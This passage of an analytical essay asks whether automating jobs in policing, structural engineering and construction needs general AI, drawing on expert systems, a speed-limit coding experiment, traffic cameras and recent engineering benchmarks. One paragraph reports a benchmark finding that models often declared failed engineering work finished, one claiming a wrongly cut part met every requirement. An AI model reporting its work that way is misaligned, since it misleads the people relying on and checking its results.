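Eliciting the rules for MYCIN and XCON was slow but feasible. But their tasks suited the method unusually well. DEC had designed and documented most of the parts that XCON dealt with, and doctors learn a good deal of medicine from textbooks. Both programs received their information in words and numbers. XCON worked from a written order, and a doctor examined the patient before typing the findings into MYCIN. People did the looking and listening, so these systems hardly tested Polanyi's claim where it is most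 convincing, on skills such as recognising a face. Even explicit rules can leave out a lot, as an experiment in programming a speed limit showed.

XCON's main problem was keeping its rules up to date, which has little to do with tacit knowledge. DEC kept releasing new products, so even rules that were easy to state went out of date. A system that had learned to configure computers from past orders would also have gone out of date, and DEC would have had to find example orders for products it had just launched.

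The medical program MYCIN could give dangerous advice on cases outside its scope. In 1984 John McCarthy pointed out that, if a doctor told it a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration long before then. A doctor would know to replace the lost fluids, so the omission matters much less if MYCIN only advises. Cyc tried to supply the background knowledge that such programs lacked.

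This last failure best supports the argument for general AI, but it comes from MYCIN's narrowness, not its rules. A system trained on thousands of antibiotic prescription records but given no information about fluids would make the same mistake.

### Machines that don't copy the worker

Autor's reasoning assumes that a machine has to do a task the way the worker does, which the economist Daniel Susskind disputes. Autor and Price (2013) draw the distinction this objection needs in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*: a task is a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill is part of a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. An employer wants the output, so if a machine can produce it some other way, it doesn't matter that nobody can describe the skill. In 2003, Autor and colleagues made a similar point when they noted that cash machines had replaced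 much of the work of bank tellers without being able to verify a signature or make polite conversation.

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, who could not have fully explained how he judged a position. Its programmers did not need to extract his intuition, because the program could examine about 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue was largely hand-specified, so a worker's tacit knowledge rules out such programs only where nobody has found a different method of doing the work. Deep Blue's method depended on the exact rules of chess, which let a program calculate the position that follows from any move. Nobody can calculate in that way what two people in a shop will do if an officer asks one of them to step outside.

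Danaher takes the objection further with an example from Jerry Kaplan, a writer on AI. A swarm of drones with spray nozzles, controlled by a remote computer, could replace a house painter, so the replacement needn't be a humanoid on a ladder. Autor was unimpressed by Amazon's Kiva robots, which only carry shelving units across a level floor to people who pick out the goods. Danaher replies that such robots might be part of a larger system that does replace the workers. He also sees no reason to treat Autor's two ways round the paradox as alternatives, since a firm can simplify a workplace and then use data from it to train machines.

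Susskind now thinks that the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks is no longer a useful guide to what machines can do. The 2003 paper supports his view with one of its own examples of a non-routine task, reading the handwriting on cheques. Banks were already doing this in the late 1990s with neural networks trained on samples of handwriting.

### What a machine needs in order to learn

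The best reply to Susskind is that learning has requirements of its own. In the simplest kind, a designer collects examples, each with an input *x* and a correct output *y*, and adjusts a program *f* to make its total error as small as possible:

Σ L(f(x), y)

Here *L* measures how bad it is to answer *f(x)* when the right answer is *y*, and Σ adds this up over all the examples. For a cheque, *x* is an image and *y* is the amount of money. People don't have to explain how to recognise a 7, but they do have to supply the examples and choose *L*, and both can be difficult when knowledge is tacit.

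Some skilled work leaves no examples for a machine to learn from unless someone records it. Piore describes construction workers in Qatar, high up on flimsy scaffolding and without a common language, who keep one another from falling by coordinating their movements. With the police call, the problem may lie more in choosing *L*. An officer who sends everyone home quietly has done well by most measures, unless one of them attacks another a week later.

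Autor also doubted that machine-learning systems would account for important exceptions or the purposes that objects serve. He cited IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but answered "Toronto" in a category about US cities. Danaher thought this was a weak basis for a long-term forecast because the technology was improving so fast, and he has turned out to be right on that point.

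Language is the clearest case. In a text prepared for a 2019 conference, Piore suggests that one could almost say language *is* tacit knowledge. Linguists can describe its grammar, but native speakers don't learn it from those descriptions, the rules have many exceptions, and usage keeps changing. Language models have since learned to write fluently without anyone programming in a grammar. They learned from enormous quantities of text, with the next word as the correct output. So machines can acquire at least one large body of tacit knowledge, if people have left enough examples of it.

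There is some evidence that language models can also learn skilled work from examples, without written rules. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a firm that was introducing a language-model assistant to suggest replies during text chats. Its developers had trained it on earlier conversations, along with data on how each one turned out and whether the agent was a top performer. Agents with access to the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gains were largest for less experienced and less skilled agents, while the most experienced gained little speed and lost a little quality. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The three economists suggest that the assistant had picked up what the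 best agents did and passed it on to newcomers, without the best agents having to explain it.

Customer support by text chat suits learning from examples about as well as configuring computers suited if-then rules. The whole conversation is on record, and the firm can see whether it solved the problem. A firm with such records can train a system for that one task. Polanyi's paradox therefore counts against programs whose rules people have to write, but not against task-specific systems in general. General systems might have an advantage where records are scarce, if what they have learned from other work lets them manage with fewer examples. People's inability to state their rules is not evidence for that advantage.

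## Policing: rules, discretion and automated enforcement

Few records show what a good officer notices, but it is fairly clear that officers spend most of their time on things other than crime. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor, writes in *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* that American patrol officers direct traffic, attend accidents, settle disputes without using the law, deal with people who are homeless or mentally ill, and sometimes just drive around. They make few arrests and rarely fire a gun. Jeff Asher and Ben Horwitz looked at data from a handful of American police departments for the *New York Times* in 2020 and found that violent crime took up only about 4% of officers' time.

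Joh thinks this makes policing a better candidate for automation than most people assume. Traffic offences such as speeding or an expired registration have fairly definite conditions. Paperwork after an arrest can take several hours of a shift. One patent describes an autonomous police car that would collect a suspect from the arresting officer, test them for alcohol or drugs, check for outstanding warrants and read them their rights.

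But work that has nothing to do with crime can still be hard to write rules for. The quarrel over a refund may involve no offence, and settling it without an arrest is some of the least rule-like work an officer does. The sociologist Egon Bittner, who studied patrol officers in the 1960s and 1970s, thought that no list of offences could explain why people call the police. He thought they call because something is happening that shouldn't be, and somebody needs to act now, if necessary by force. The calls are all urgent, and the police get the ones no other service can deal with in time. If a city sends its mental health calls to a team of nurses, the police still get the calls that nobody has sorted yet. Step 1 of the argument, that nobody can list the cases in advance, is therefore about as plausible for policing as for any job.

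### Discretion and open texture

Officers also decide how, or whether, to apply the rules they do have. This is usually called *discretion*. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that police officers, teachers and welfare workers have too many rules and too little time to follow them all, so they have to choose, and that their choices add up to the policy the public experiences. For example, most American officers allow a driver 5 to 10 mph over the limit before they consider a ticket, according to *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (Ars Technica, 2013).

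Sometimes an officer has to use judgement because the rule doesn't settle the case. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that says "no vehicles in the park". The rule plainly excludes a car, but whether it also excludes a bicycle, roller skates or a child's toy car is much less clear. Hart later called this *open texture*: general words have a core of settled meaning and a margin where reasonable people disagree. His opponent Lon Fuller replied with a military truck that some local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, yet it is doubtful that the rule should exclude it. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020) explains this doubt by the rule's purpose, since a memorial poses no risk comparable to that of moving traffic.

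Hart gave two causes for open texture. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and because they can't, they haven't fully settled what they want. A more intelligent machine might help with the foresight. But if a town council never considered electric scooters, there is no decision about them for the machine to find, however intelligent it is. A general system might well make a sensible choice, perhaps a better one than the park keeper's, but it would be making a new decision.

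### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit seems much easier. The limit is a number, the car's speed is a number, and a driver who exceeds the limit has usually broken the law whatever she intended. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested how simple the rule really is, in a paper called *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*

The researchers took speed readings from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius during an hour-long commute and compiled a second file with the speed limits along the route. They then asked 52 programmers to write software that would find the violations and issue mock tickets. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, as Ars Technica reports. They had two weeks and did not collaborate. One group had to implement "the letter of the law", while another worked from a written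 specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

*Strict-ish liability?*, an Oxford Uehiro Centre post about the experiment, reports that results ranged from no tickets at all to one for every reading above the limit. A later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), puts the possible total for a typical driver at over 500 tickets on a one-hour trip, or about one every seven seconds. At most two police cars were waiting along the route on any given day.

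Programs can differ this much even when nobody has made an arithmetic mistake. Suppose, as an invented example, that the limit is 55 mph and a car's successive readings are 54, 56, 57, 55, 56, 58, 61, 57, 54 and 56.

| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit | 7 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above the limit | 3 |
| Each reading more than 5 mph above the limit | 1 |
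| Each reading more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

If the sensor took readings twice as often, a program of the first type would issue roughly twice as many tickets for the same driving. The students had to decide whether continuous speeding was one offence or many, and whether to tolerate minor infractions. They could also have asked whether speeding for longer made the offence more serious. The data gave them a good reason to tolerate minor infractions, because the Prius exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit.

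The researchers afterwards asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own software, and the programmers said no. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) mentions one exception, a programmer who would agree if she could add a backdoor for herself.

Shay and her colleagues concluded that the programmers' assumptions had become a hidden bias that the software would apply identically to everyone. They warned governments against leaving such decisions to outside contractors, and recommended that someone with rule-making authority make them, that a standards body oversee automated enforcement, and that the code be open to inspection. They also doubted that fully automated enforcement was desirable, even for speeding.

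The experiment is good evidence that a simple rule can leave important choices open. It isn't evidence that programs fail in unforeseen situations, because the programmers had every reading in front of them. Their difficulty was that legislators had never defined what counts as one offence. Legislators hadn't needed to, because an officer with a speed gun takes a single reading as the car goes by. One more sentence in the law could settle this, for example by counting consecutive readings above the limit as a single offence. The researchers similarly write that interpretations can vary widely unless the responsible body takes precautions, such as drafting a specification and testing the software.

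### How far a specification can go

Other attempts to turn law into code suggest that specifications work quite well for some laws. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes a project in which legally trained people coded parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on key terms. The paper also reports that Mlang, a system for running the French tax rules, passed all 476 usable test cases that lawyers at the tax administration had written for 2018.

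Lawyers could also check the code directly if they could read it, and *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language designed to make that possible. Its designers gave some lawyers a two-hour course and then showed them code with a deliberate bug. Seven said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly, but only two of those seven spotted the bug. The designers found this result very encouraging, but it also seems to mean that five lawyers were willing to vouch for faulty code.

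When nobody writes a careful specification, programmers make the missing decisions themselves. Tachographs record how long lorry drivers work and rest, and software checks the records against European regulations. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) found that the regulations were often unclear, so programmers were deciding what was legal. One drastic remedy would be to make the software the official law. The same paper objects that this would remove the ambiguity but make the law rigid, since a driver could then challenge only the law and not how someone had applied it.

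Most of the rules that govern an officer's judgement are harder to turn into code than rules on tax or rest breaks. Surden argues in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* that some areas of law yield much more determinate outcomes than others. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who think that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code, while a provision that calls for judgement needs a human decision-maker. In the United States, an officer who wants to stop someone in the street needs "reasonable suspicion". Joh explains that the Supreme Court ties this standard to what a trained, experienced officer can perceive in conduct that would look innocent to anyone else. So the legal rule itself relies on tacit knowledge. The courts expect the officer to explain the stop, but explaining one stop afterwards is much easier than writing a rule for all stops beforehand.

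Some reformers want legislators to write more rules for the police in advance. *Policing in a Democracy Without Privacy* expresses doubt that this will be as easy as the reformers hope, or that they will like the resulting rules.

### Speed and red-light cameras

Traffic cameras avoid most of these problems by handling very little of an officer's job. A red-light camera takes pictures when a car enters the junction after the lights have changed, often with a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The pictures show the date, time and speed. Software can read the number plate, look up the owner's address, and print and post the ticket. In some places a member of staff briefly checks the ticket before it goes out, but nobody has to work out why the driver went through.

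Governments changed the law and its procedures, in effect simplifying the offence, so that machines could enforce it. An officer who stops a car tickets the driver, but a camera may not show who is driving, so automatic citations go to the car's owner, as *AI and Microdirectives* notes. Many American states made owners liable and treat the ticket as a civil penalty, with no effect on anyone's driving licence. Authorities also turned the officer's tolerance into a fixed number. One Czech scheme issues a ticket only to cars at least 14 km/h over the limit, with a larger fine above a second threshold. In that scheme, someone with authority has already made the kinds of choices that divided the 52 programmers.

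Speed cameras appear to reduce crashes. The encyclopedia article *Speed limit enforcement* summarises a review of 28 studies, all of which found fewer crashes near the cameras after they were introduced. The reductions ranged from 8% to 49% for all crashes, and from 11% to 44% for those that killed or seriously injured someone. Some of this may be luck, because authorities tend to put cameras where there has recently been a bad run of crashes, which usually ends by itself. Studies of wider areas also found reductions, of 9% to 35%, which counts against the explanation that drivers just brake at the camera and speed up again. The evidence on red-light cameras is more mixed. Council and colleagues, who studied 132 junctions for the US Federal Highway Administration in 2005, found about 25% fewer right-angle collisions but about 15% more rear-end ones, presumably because more drivers braked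 hard at the lights.

A traffic camera running a hand-specified program can take over a task that police officers used to do, at any hour and for every car that passes. That is evidence against the idea that policing as a whole needs general AI. But officers do more at a traffic stop than write a ticket. They may smell alcohol or notice that a passenger is frightened. They also use minor offences as a pretext to look for drugs and guns, as Joh points out, and cameras end that practice, for better or worse. Cameras replace the part of the stop that is easiest to define, and the rest is either left to officers or not done.

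### AI tools in police work

Newer tools take on less definite parts of the job, mostly by assisting officers. In 2024 Axon, the largest American supplier of police body cameras, launched Draft One, which helps officers write reports. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a large language model to turn the transcript into a first draft, which the officer corrects and signs. Police forces that buy it are paying for general AI adapted to a single task.

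Ian Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 85 officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, and found in 2024 that AI drafting didn't make writing police reports measurably faster. The trial tested an early version and measured time rather than quality, so it doesn't rule out that AI drafting improves reports or that newer versions save time. The drafts can also contain errors an officer wouldn't make. In late 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, said that a program on trial had produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog, apparently because a Disney film was playing in the background. An officer would catch that immediately, but would be much more likely to miss a remark made in a noisy shop and attributed to the wrong person.

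Some American emergency centres use AI voice assistants on their non-emergency lines. Aurelian's assistant takes reports of problems such as noise and badly parked cars, and transfers the caller to a person if the call turns out to be an emergency. It makes a first attempt at working out what kind of trouble a call involves, but its task is easier than the officer's because the caller has already chosen the non-emergency line and the assistant can transfer doubtful calls to a person.

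Physical robots are further behind. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) surveys machines from flying drones to underwater robots, and looks at their use in first response, the use of force, law enforcement and proactive policing. They vary a lot in how much they can do without a person. Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018, but a pilot flies each one and officers interpret the video. The K5, a 300-pound patrol robot made by Knightscope, can scan 1,500 number plates a minute at an estimated cost of $6.25 an hour, as Hartzog and colleagues report. When New York's police tried one in the Times Square subway station in 2023, officers had to accompany it, and the city withdrew it within five months.

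People have supplied most of the flexibility, which is the division of labour that Langlois expected. During a standoff in July 2016, police in Dallas attached a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. *Policing Police Robots* calls this a makeshift solution. It shows that a narrow machine can be used in a situation its designers never considered if its operators can improvise.

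### Whether a machine should decide

Some people would say that a machine shouldn't handle the call to the shop, even if it could do so as well as a good officer. Better AI would resolve doubts about ability, but not this objection.

Hartzog and colleagues raise both. On ability, they describe a robotic car that slides through a stop sign on snow and records a proper stop because its wheels weren't turning, and a driver who speeds to get someone to hospital. They argue that automated systems can't account for such circumstances because designers have to make all the decisions in advance. That was a fair description of most software in 2015, but it is less true of current language models, which can reasonably assess an excuse that nobody anticipated. They would still need a way to check the facts, such as whether there was snow on the road.

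Hartzog and colleagues' other arguments don't depend on what the machine can do. Legislators wrote many laws assuming that enforcement would be patchy and expensive. The National Academies warn that enforcing speed limits that most drivers ignore would overwhelm police, prosecutors and courts. Automation removes that practical limit on enforcement, and a more capable machine would remove more of it. Hartzog and colleagues also think that judgements of guilt should involve people, because people have to live under the law, while a computer has no stake in it. They propose that whenever a government automates one stage of enforcement, it should keep a person at another to review the evidence, check the decision or hear the appeal.

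Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) finds that European data protection law has embraced such a right and that American law is moving in the same direction, but that no jurisdiction has defined it precisely. A weak version may protect very little. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* opens with the story of a Tennessee woman whom police arrested in July 2025 for fraud in North Dakota after AI had linked her to the case. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges. Human involvement in her arrest and detention didn't protect her.

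An officer with the discretion to let one driver off can also use it to pick on another. Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation could make enforcement more consistent, but consistent enforcement is not necessarily fairer. *Automated Stategraft* (Gipson Rankin, Moses and Powers, 2024) argues that American cities use camera fines to cover budget shortfalls and that the burden falls most heavily on Black communities. Voters can also reject automated enforcement. In Arlington, Texas, campaigners collected more than 11,000 signatures to put red-light cameras on the ballot in 2015, and 59% of voters supported a ban.

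These objections matter for step 5 of the argument, which assumes that employers will buy whatever system can do the job. A rule that a person must make a decision excludes both general and task-specific systems from making it, but it probably restricts general systems more. Many people will accept an automatic fine for a measurable offence, which a hand-specified program can already issue. They are much less likely to accept a machine that decides whom to arrest or when to use force, yet a police force would need general AI most for those decisions. If that resistance lasts, the police may buy general systems mainly for drafting, searching and answering calls, however capable the systems become.

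## Engineering and construction: what has been automated and what has not

The objection to letting machines decide matters less in engineering than in policing, because few people mind whether a person or a computer works out how deep a steel beam should be. Engineers have also left calculations to computer programs for decades. Following one beam from the client's brief to the approved design shows how much of the job those programs do.

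### One steel beam

When a company wants a new office floor, the engineer asks what will go on it, where columns would be in the way, and whether the company might want to rearrange the space later. Structural software plays no part in this conversation.

The engineer then chooses assumptions, for example that the beams are 6 m long and 3 m apart, that each square metre of floor weighs 4 kilonewtons (about the weight of 400 kg), and that people and furniture add another 3 kilonewtons. The engineer also assumes that each beam rests on a simple support at either end and that the floor slab keeps it from twisting sideways. Building codes list typical loads for uses such as offices and shops, but someone has to decide which entry fits.

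From here on, programs do most of the work. European rules multiply the permanent load by 1.35 and the variable load by 1.5 as safety margins, so the load on each metre of beam is

w = (1.35 × 4 + 1.5 × 3) × 3 = 29.7 kN/m

The bending effect is greatest in the middle of the beam, where it is

M = wL²/8 = 29.7 × 6² / 8 ≈ 134 kNm

Dividing this by 355 N/mm², the strength of a common grade of steel, gives the resistance to bending that the beam's cross-section must have, 376 cm³. A standard beam about 31 cm deep has 403 cm³, so it is strong enough. It would sag by about 13 mm under the people and furniture, within a common limit of 17 mm. As with multiplication, a few formulas cover an unlimited number of cases, and a program can check a whole catalogue of beams almost instantly.

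In a real building the beams and columns push on one another, so engineers use *finite-element analysis*. The program divides the structure into small pieces and describes how much each piece resists being moved. It then solves

K u = F

where F lists the loads, K combines the stiffness of all the pieces, and u is the unknown movement at every joint. From the movements it can calculate the force in each beam and column. *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (2025) names Ansys, Abaqus and SAP2000 among the usual commercial programs. The solving is automatic, but *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026) describes building the model as still highly manual and labour-intensive.

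The program will also solve a model that doesn't match the real structure. Suppose the engineer enters the ends of the beam as rigidly fixed, when the real bolted connections let them rotate. The largest bending effect in the model is then wL²/12, or 89 kNm, and the program accepts a beam with a section modulus of only 251 cm³. The real beam has to resist a bending effect 50% larger. The arithmetic is right, but no input represents the bolts. The model is also wrong if the company later fills the floor with heavy filing stacks. At 7.5 kN per square metre instead of 3, the bending effect rises to about 225 kNm, and the beam that passed can resist only 143 kNm.

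An experienced engineer might catch the first mistake because the beam looks thin for its length, and prevent the second by asking about storage. The engineer also takes responsibility for the design, and another person usually reviews it before construction. So hand-specified programs calculate the loads, analyse the structure and check its strength, while people decide what to calculate and whether to trust the results.

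### Checking a design against the building code

A building has to pass many checks besides strength checks, including those for fire escapes, ramps and ventilation. Researchers have long tried to automate these too. *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling* (2025) describes the usual procedure. People translate the building code into rules a computer can apply, and prepare a digital model of the building. Software then applies the rules to the model and records any violations.

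Software can easily apply a rule that every escape door must be at least 850 mm wide if the building model lists each door with its width. It may miss a door that the designer drew as a plain gap in the wall, so someone has to prepare the model first.

Other clauses are harder to translate. A code may require an "adequate" escape route, or a hospital room that gives patients privacy. *Automated compliance checking in healthcare building design* (Soliman-Junior, Tzortzopoulos and colleagues, 2021) reports that subjective requirements like these in the British rules for health buildings have limited automated checking. *Capabilities of rule representations for automated compliance checking in healthcare buildings* (Zhang, Nisbet and colleagues, 2023) finds that existing ways of writing rules for computers can express only some of what the standards require.

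A single percentage for the share of clauses a computer can check wouldn't mean much, because it depends on how many vague requirements the researchers were willing to make precise. "Wide enough for a bed to pass", for example, becomes checkable once somebody picks a bed and a turning circle. The 52 programmers who automated a speed limit had to make similar choices. A percentage also gives a clause about door handles as much weight as one about escape from a fire.

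Translated rules go out of date as well. Dimyadi et al. (2020) mention reports that rules written directly into checking software are expensive to maintain because regulations change often. XCON had a similar problem, because DEC's new products kept changing its rules. Dimyadi et al.'s project in New Zealand tested how far the building code's supporting documents could become computable rules that are easier to update. *Exploring the potential of parallel drafting of building regulations* proposes that regulators write a formal version alongside the ordinary text. Regulators would then have to settle the awkward cases in advance, where they can. This wouldn't help with requirements they left vague on purpose to give architects some freedom.

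AI models trained for a specific task can do some of the visual checks. The 2025 paper on compliance checking mentions a system that learned to find accessibility problems in building models, such as ramps that are too steep, with 95% accuracy.

### Tests of general models on engineering work

General models might be able to do the parts of the job that structural programs leave to people. Researchers have tested this extensively since 2025, and the results depend heavily on which part they tested.

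An early test, *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025), gave models 101 whole design problems from nine fields, each with a specification to meet. It ran their designs through simulations, so any design that met the specification could pass. OpenAI's o3 did best overall, with 34% of its attempts passing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 50% on the 13 structural problems, while every model scored zero on analogue circuits. Those models are now well over a year old, so the scores are mainly useful as a starting point.

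*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 50 tasks closer to the beam example, three times each. Given a request in words, the language model had to build a structural model, run the analysis and write a report, and an attempt succeeded only if it passed every required check. With only general instructions about structures, the language models produced a structural model in 87% of attempts, but matched the reference structure in only 25% and passed every check in 22%. Extra validation and guidance for particular kinds of structure raised the overall success rate to 82.9%, and the best language model, GLM-5.2, reached 97.3%.

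So the general models could do this work, but only after people had written down a lot about frames, trusses and beams for them. The two conditions differed in several ways at once, as Qin and colleagues point out, so it isn't clear which addition mattered most. The software that organised the model's steps seems to have mattered less. When the researchers replaced it with a general-purpose alternative but kept the engineering tools, GLM-5.2 still reached 96.7%, though it took about twice as long.

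Another 50 tasks contained missing information, contradictions or impossible requests. The models asked a question in about 96% of the cases that called for one, and they almost always refrained from analysing a structure when they should have. This favours the models, because a rule-based program with a missing load either stops with an error or treats the load as zero. But the researchers had planted these problems. The fixed beam ends in the earlier example don't contradict anything in the request, and only someone who thinks about the bolts would question them.

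Language models also make mistakes when building structural models. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 90% on ten irregular building frames, and a typical error was giving a column the properties of a beam. The analysis still runs with such an error, so an engineer has to find it by inspecting the structural model.

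The strongest models often fail to find their own errors. In *EngiWorld* (2026), Gao, Qu and colleagues had seven models operate professional engineering software and used other programs to inspect the files the models produced. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 44.7 out of 100. In 74% of its failures, it had declared the work finished, as had GPT-5.6 Sol in 87% of its own. In one run, a model cut a channel into the wrong face of a part and then reported that the design met every requirement.

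The models did much worse on work that passed through several programs in a fixed order, succeeding in 6 of 168 attempts. On four of these tasks, Gao and colleagues also let the models choose their own software and method. The models then succeeded in 13 of 28 attempts, compared with none of 28 on the fixed version. So they could often do the engineering, and had trouble mainly with moving files between programs. A firm that has used the same programs for twenty years may not want to give a model that choice.

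*CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these tests, used real drawings of bridges and tunnels and included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra answered 93% to 95% of questions about the drawings correctly and scored 91.2 out of 100 for redrawing a page as an editable file. It then had to revise an existing page to reflect a change, such as a wider slab. It correctly updated 47.9% of the values that had to change, and its page score was lower than the old page would have earned if copied unchanged.

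In one task, the change lengthened a steel bar, which affected the other bars, their number and the total amount of steel. Astra calculated one length as 7,902 mm instead of the 8,712 mm in the designer's drawing and left another bar unchanged, so its totals were wrong. These values follow from one another by simple rules, such as calculating the number of bars from the width and the spacing. A conventional program for this type of bridge part would get them right every time, once somebody had written it. Here the general model was weakest on the part of the job best suited to a hand-specified program. However, the test included only 19 design tasks and didn't check whether any of the structures would stand up.

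AI models have also had difficulty making judgements about documents. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on real construction documents with planted errors. With search tools made by Nomic, the company where most of the researchers work, two of the models found the right drawing every time. The hardest task was to decide whether a contractor's proposed products complied with the drawings and specifications. No model scored above 23.1 out of 100 on this task, largely because the models reported too many problems that weren't real. The right answer also depends partly on what a professional would consider worth raising, so some of the low score may reflect disagreement with the people who wrote the answers. These models date from early 2026, and Astra's results suggest that AI has since improved at least at reading drawings.

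This is mixed evidence for step 4 of the argument, the claim that the whole job requires general intelligence. General models can now interpret a request, set up an analysis and prompt the user for missing loads, which structural software couldn't do. But they do this by running the same finite-element programs that engineers use, and they do it reliably only with guidance that people wrote for each type of structure.

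### Why a building site is not a factory

A beam that passes every check still has to be installed, and the difficulties of installation are physical. Factory machines can stay in place while the product moves past them, but on a construction site everyone has to move around the building, and each day's work changes the site. A route that was clear on Monday may have a wall across it by Thursday. Rain turns the ground to mud, and mortar sets more slowly in cold weather. Several trades share the space, so an electrician's pipe may run where a plumber planned to drill.

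Dimensions on site don't quite match the design either. ArchDaily's *New Construction Robot Lays Bricks 3 Times as Fast as Human Workers* reports that Scott Peters, a founder of Construction Robotics, told *MIT Technology Review* that a design may put a window exactly 30 feet from a corner, but on site "nothing is ever where it says it's supposed to be". A bricklayer adjusts for this without much thought. There are about 45 standard American bricks in 30 feet, so if the window is 20 mm too far along, the bricklayer can hide the error by making each joint less than half a millimetre wider.

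A robot can do this too if it measures the gap, because spreading an error over 45 joints is a simple calculation. In Langlois's terms, this variation is parametric. A pallet left in the robot's path, or a wall that another crew has started in the wrong place, is harder for a robot to handle because the right response may be to call someone.

### Machines that do one job

Construction Robotics sells a bricklaying robot called SAM100 (Semi-Automated Mason), which works from a platform beside the wall. Most published figures for its speed seem to come from the maker, and they vary a lot. The Real Deal's *Could a brick-laying robot disrupt the construction industry?* (2018) repeats a claim of 3,000 bricks in an eight-hour shift, against 300 to 600 for a person. *Bricklaying Robot Proves Valuable Tool for Industry Workers* (Buenzle, 2018) gives 300 to 400 bricks an hour. ArchDaily gives 800 to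 1,200 a day, against 300 to 500 by hand.

The hourly and daily figures are compatible if the robot lays bricks for only two to four hours a day. That is plausible because people have to set it up and move it, although the robot may also have become faster between the reports. The daily figure is more useful to an employer, and it makes the robot two or three times as fast as a bricklayer rather than six or ten times.

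The robot does only part of a bricklayer's job. Buenzle reports that masons set it up, smooth the joints and check the quality of the wall. Peters told ASME's *Safety and Efficiency, Brick by Brick* that the robot is great for long, straight walls but not meant for walls with many changes of direction. Tawfik and Ucmaz, who don't sell robots, also say that mechanical bricklaying robots are best suited to long, straight walls and often need rails to move along. On a university building in Nevada, the plan was for SAM100 to lay 60,000 of the 100,000 bricks, according to Builder's *Robot Brick Layer Slashes Construction Time*. Laying the other 40,000 presumably included much of the awkward work.

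Hadrian X, a truck with a long robotic arm made by the Australian company FBR, avoids some of these difficulties by building a different kind of wall. It places large blocks and bonds them with adhesive, so it has no mortar to handle. FBR announced in 2018 that the machine had built the walls of a three-bedroom house in under three days. It built them indoors at the company's own site. People still have to provide the foundations, roof, wiring and plumbing.

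Layout-marking robots do a smaller job. Before anyone builds the interior walls, a worker normally measures the bare floor and marks where they will go. A robot from the American company Dusty Robotics instead drives across the floor and prints the plan on it at full size. The task suits a machine because the floor is flat and the plan is already digital. Workers still have to clear the floor first, and if a column is not where the plan shows it, they have to decide who made the mistake and what to do.

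Driverless earthmoving has gone furthest in mines. Rio Tinto reported that in 2017 each of its driverless trucks in Western Australia operated for about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver. But a mining company controls its roads and sends the same trucks along them for years. On ordinary building sites, firms have used automated excavators mainly for repetitive work such as digging trenches, in areas that workers stay out of. Someone still has to survey the ground, set the route and decide what to do about unmapped cables.

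All of these machines do useful work with quite narrow abilities. People chose or prepared the places where the machines work, and they handle the setup, the corners and anything unexpected.

### Moving the work indoors

Prefabrication takes the preparation of the workplace much further. A firm makes walls, bathrooms or whole rooms in a factory, where conditions vary much less than on a building site, and then joins them together on site. Prefabrication can succeed as a business. The Japanese company Sekisui House has made parts of houses in factories since the early 1960s and has built more than two million homes. In North America, the head of a trade body for modular builders said in Pro Builder's *Katerra Received $2 Billion in Funding* that many of its nearly 500 member companies had been successful for decades. However, a trade body's members are mostly firms that have survived.

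The best-known failure is Katerra, an American company that tried to transform construction with factories and software. It spent more than $2 billion of investors' money, most of it from the Japanese firm SoftBank, and filed for bankruptcy in 2021. Construction Dive reports that it sold its factory in Spokane for $50 million and its assets in Tracy, California, for $21.25 million, together less than 4% of what it had spent.

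By the end, Katerra was making windows and air conditioning systems, designing buildings, acting as general contractor and even providing cleaning services, as Architect's *Katerra's $2 Billion Legacy* recounts. Its buildings also seem to have varied too much for standardised production. According to the blog post *Katerra*, the company planned to mass-produce a standard three-storey block of flats but never started up the factory meant to make it. Instead it mostly built other firms' designs, whose shapes didn't suit its standard wall panels. A blog is not the best authority on a bankruptcy, but the explanation makes sense, because a production line for identical panels loses much of its advantage if every customer wants a different wall.

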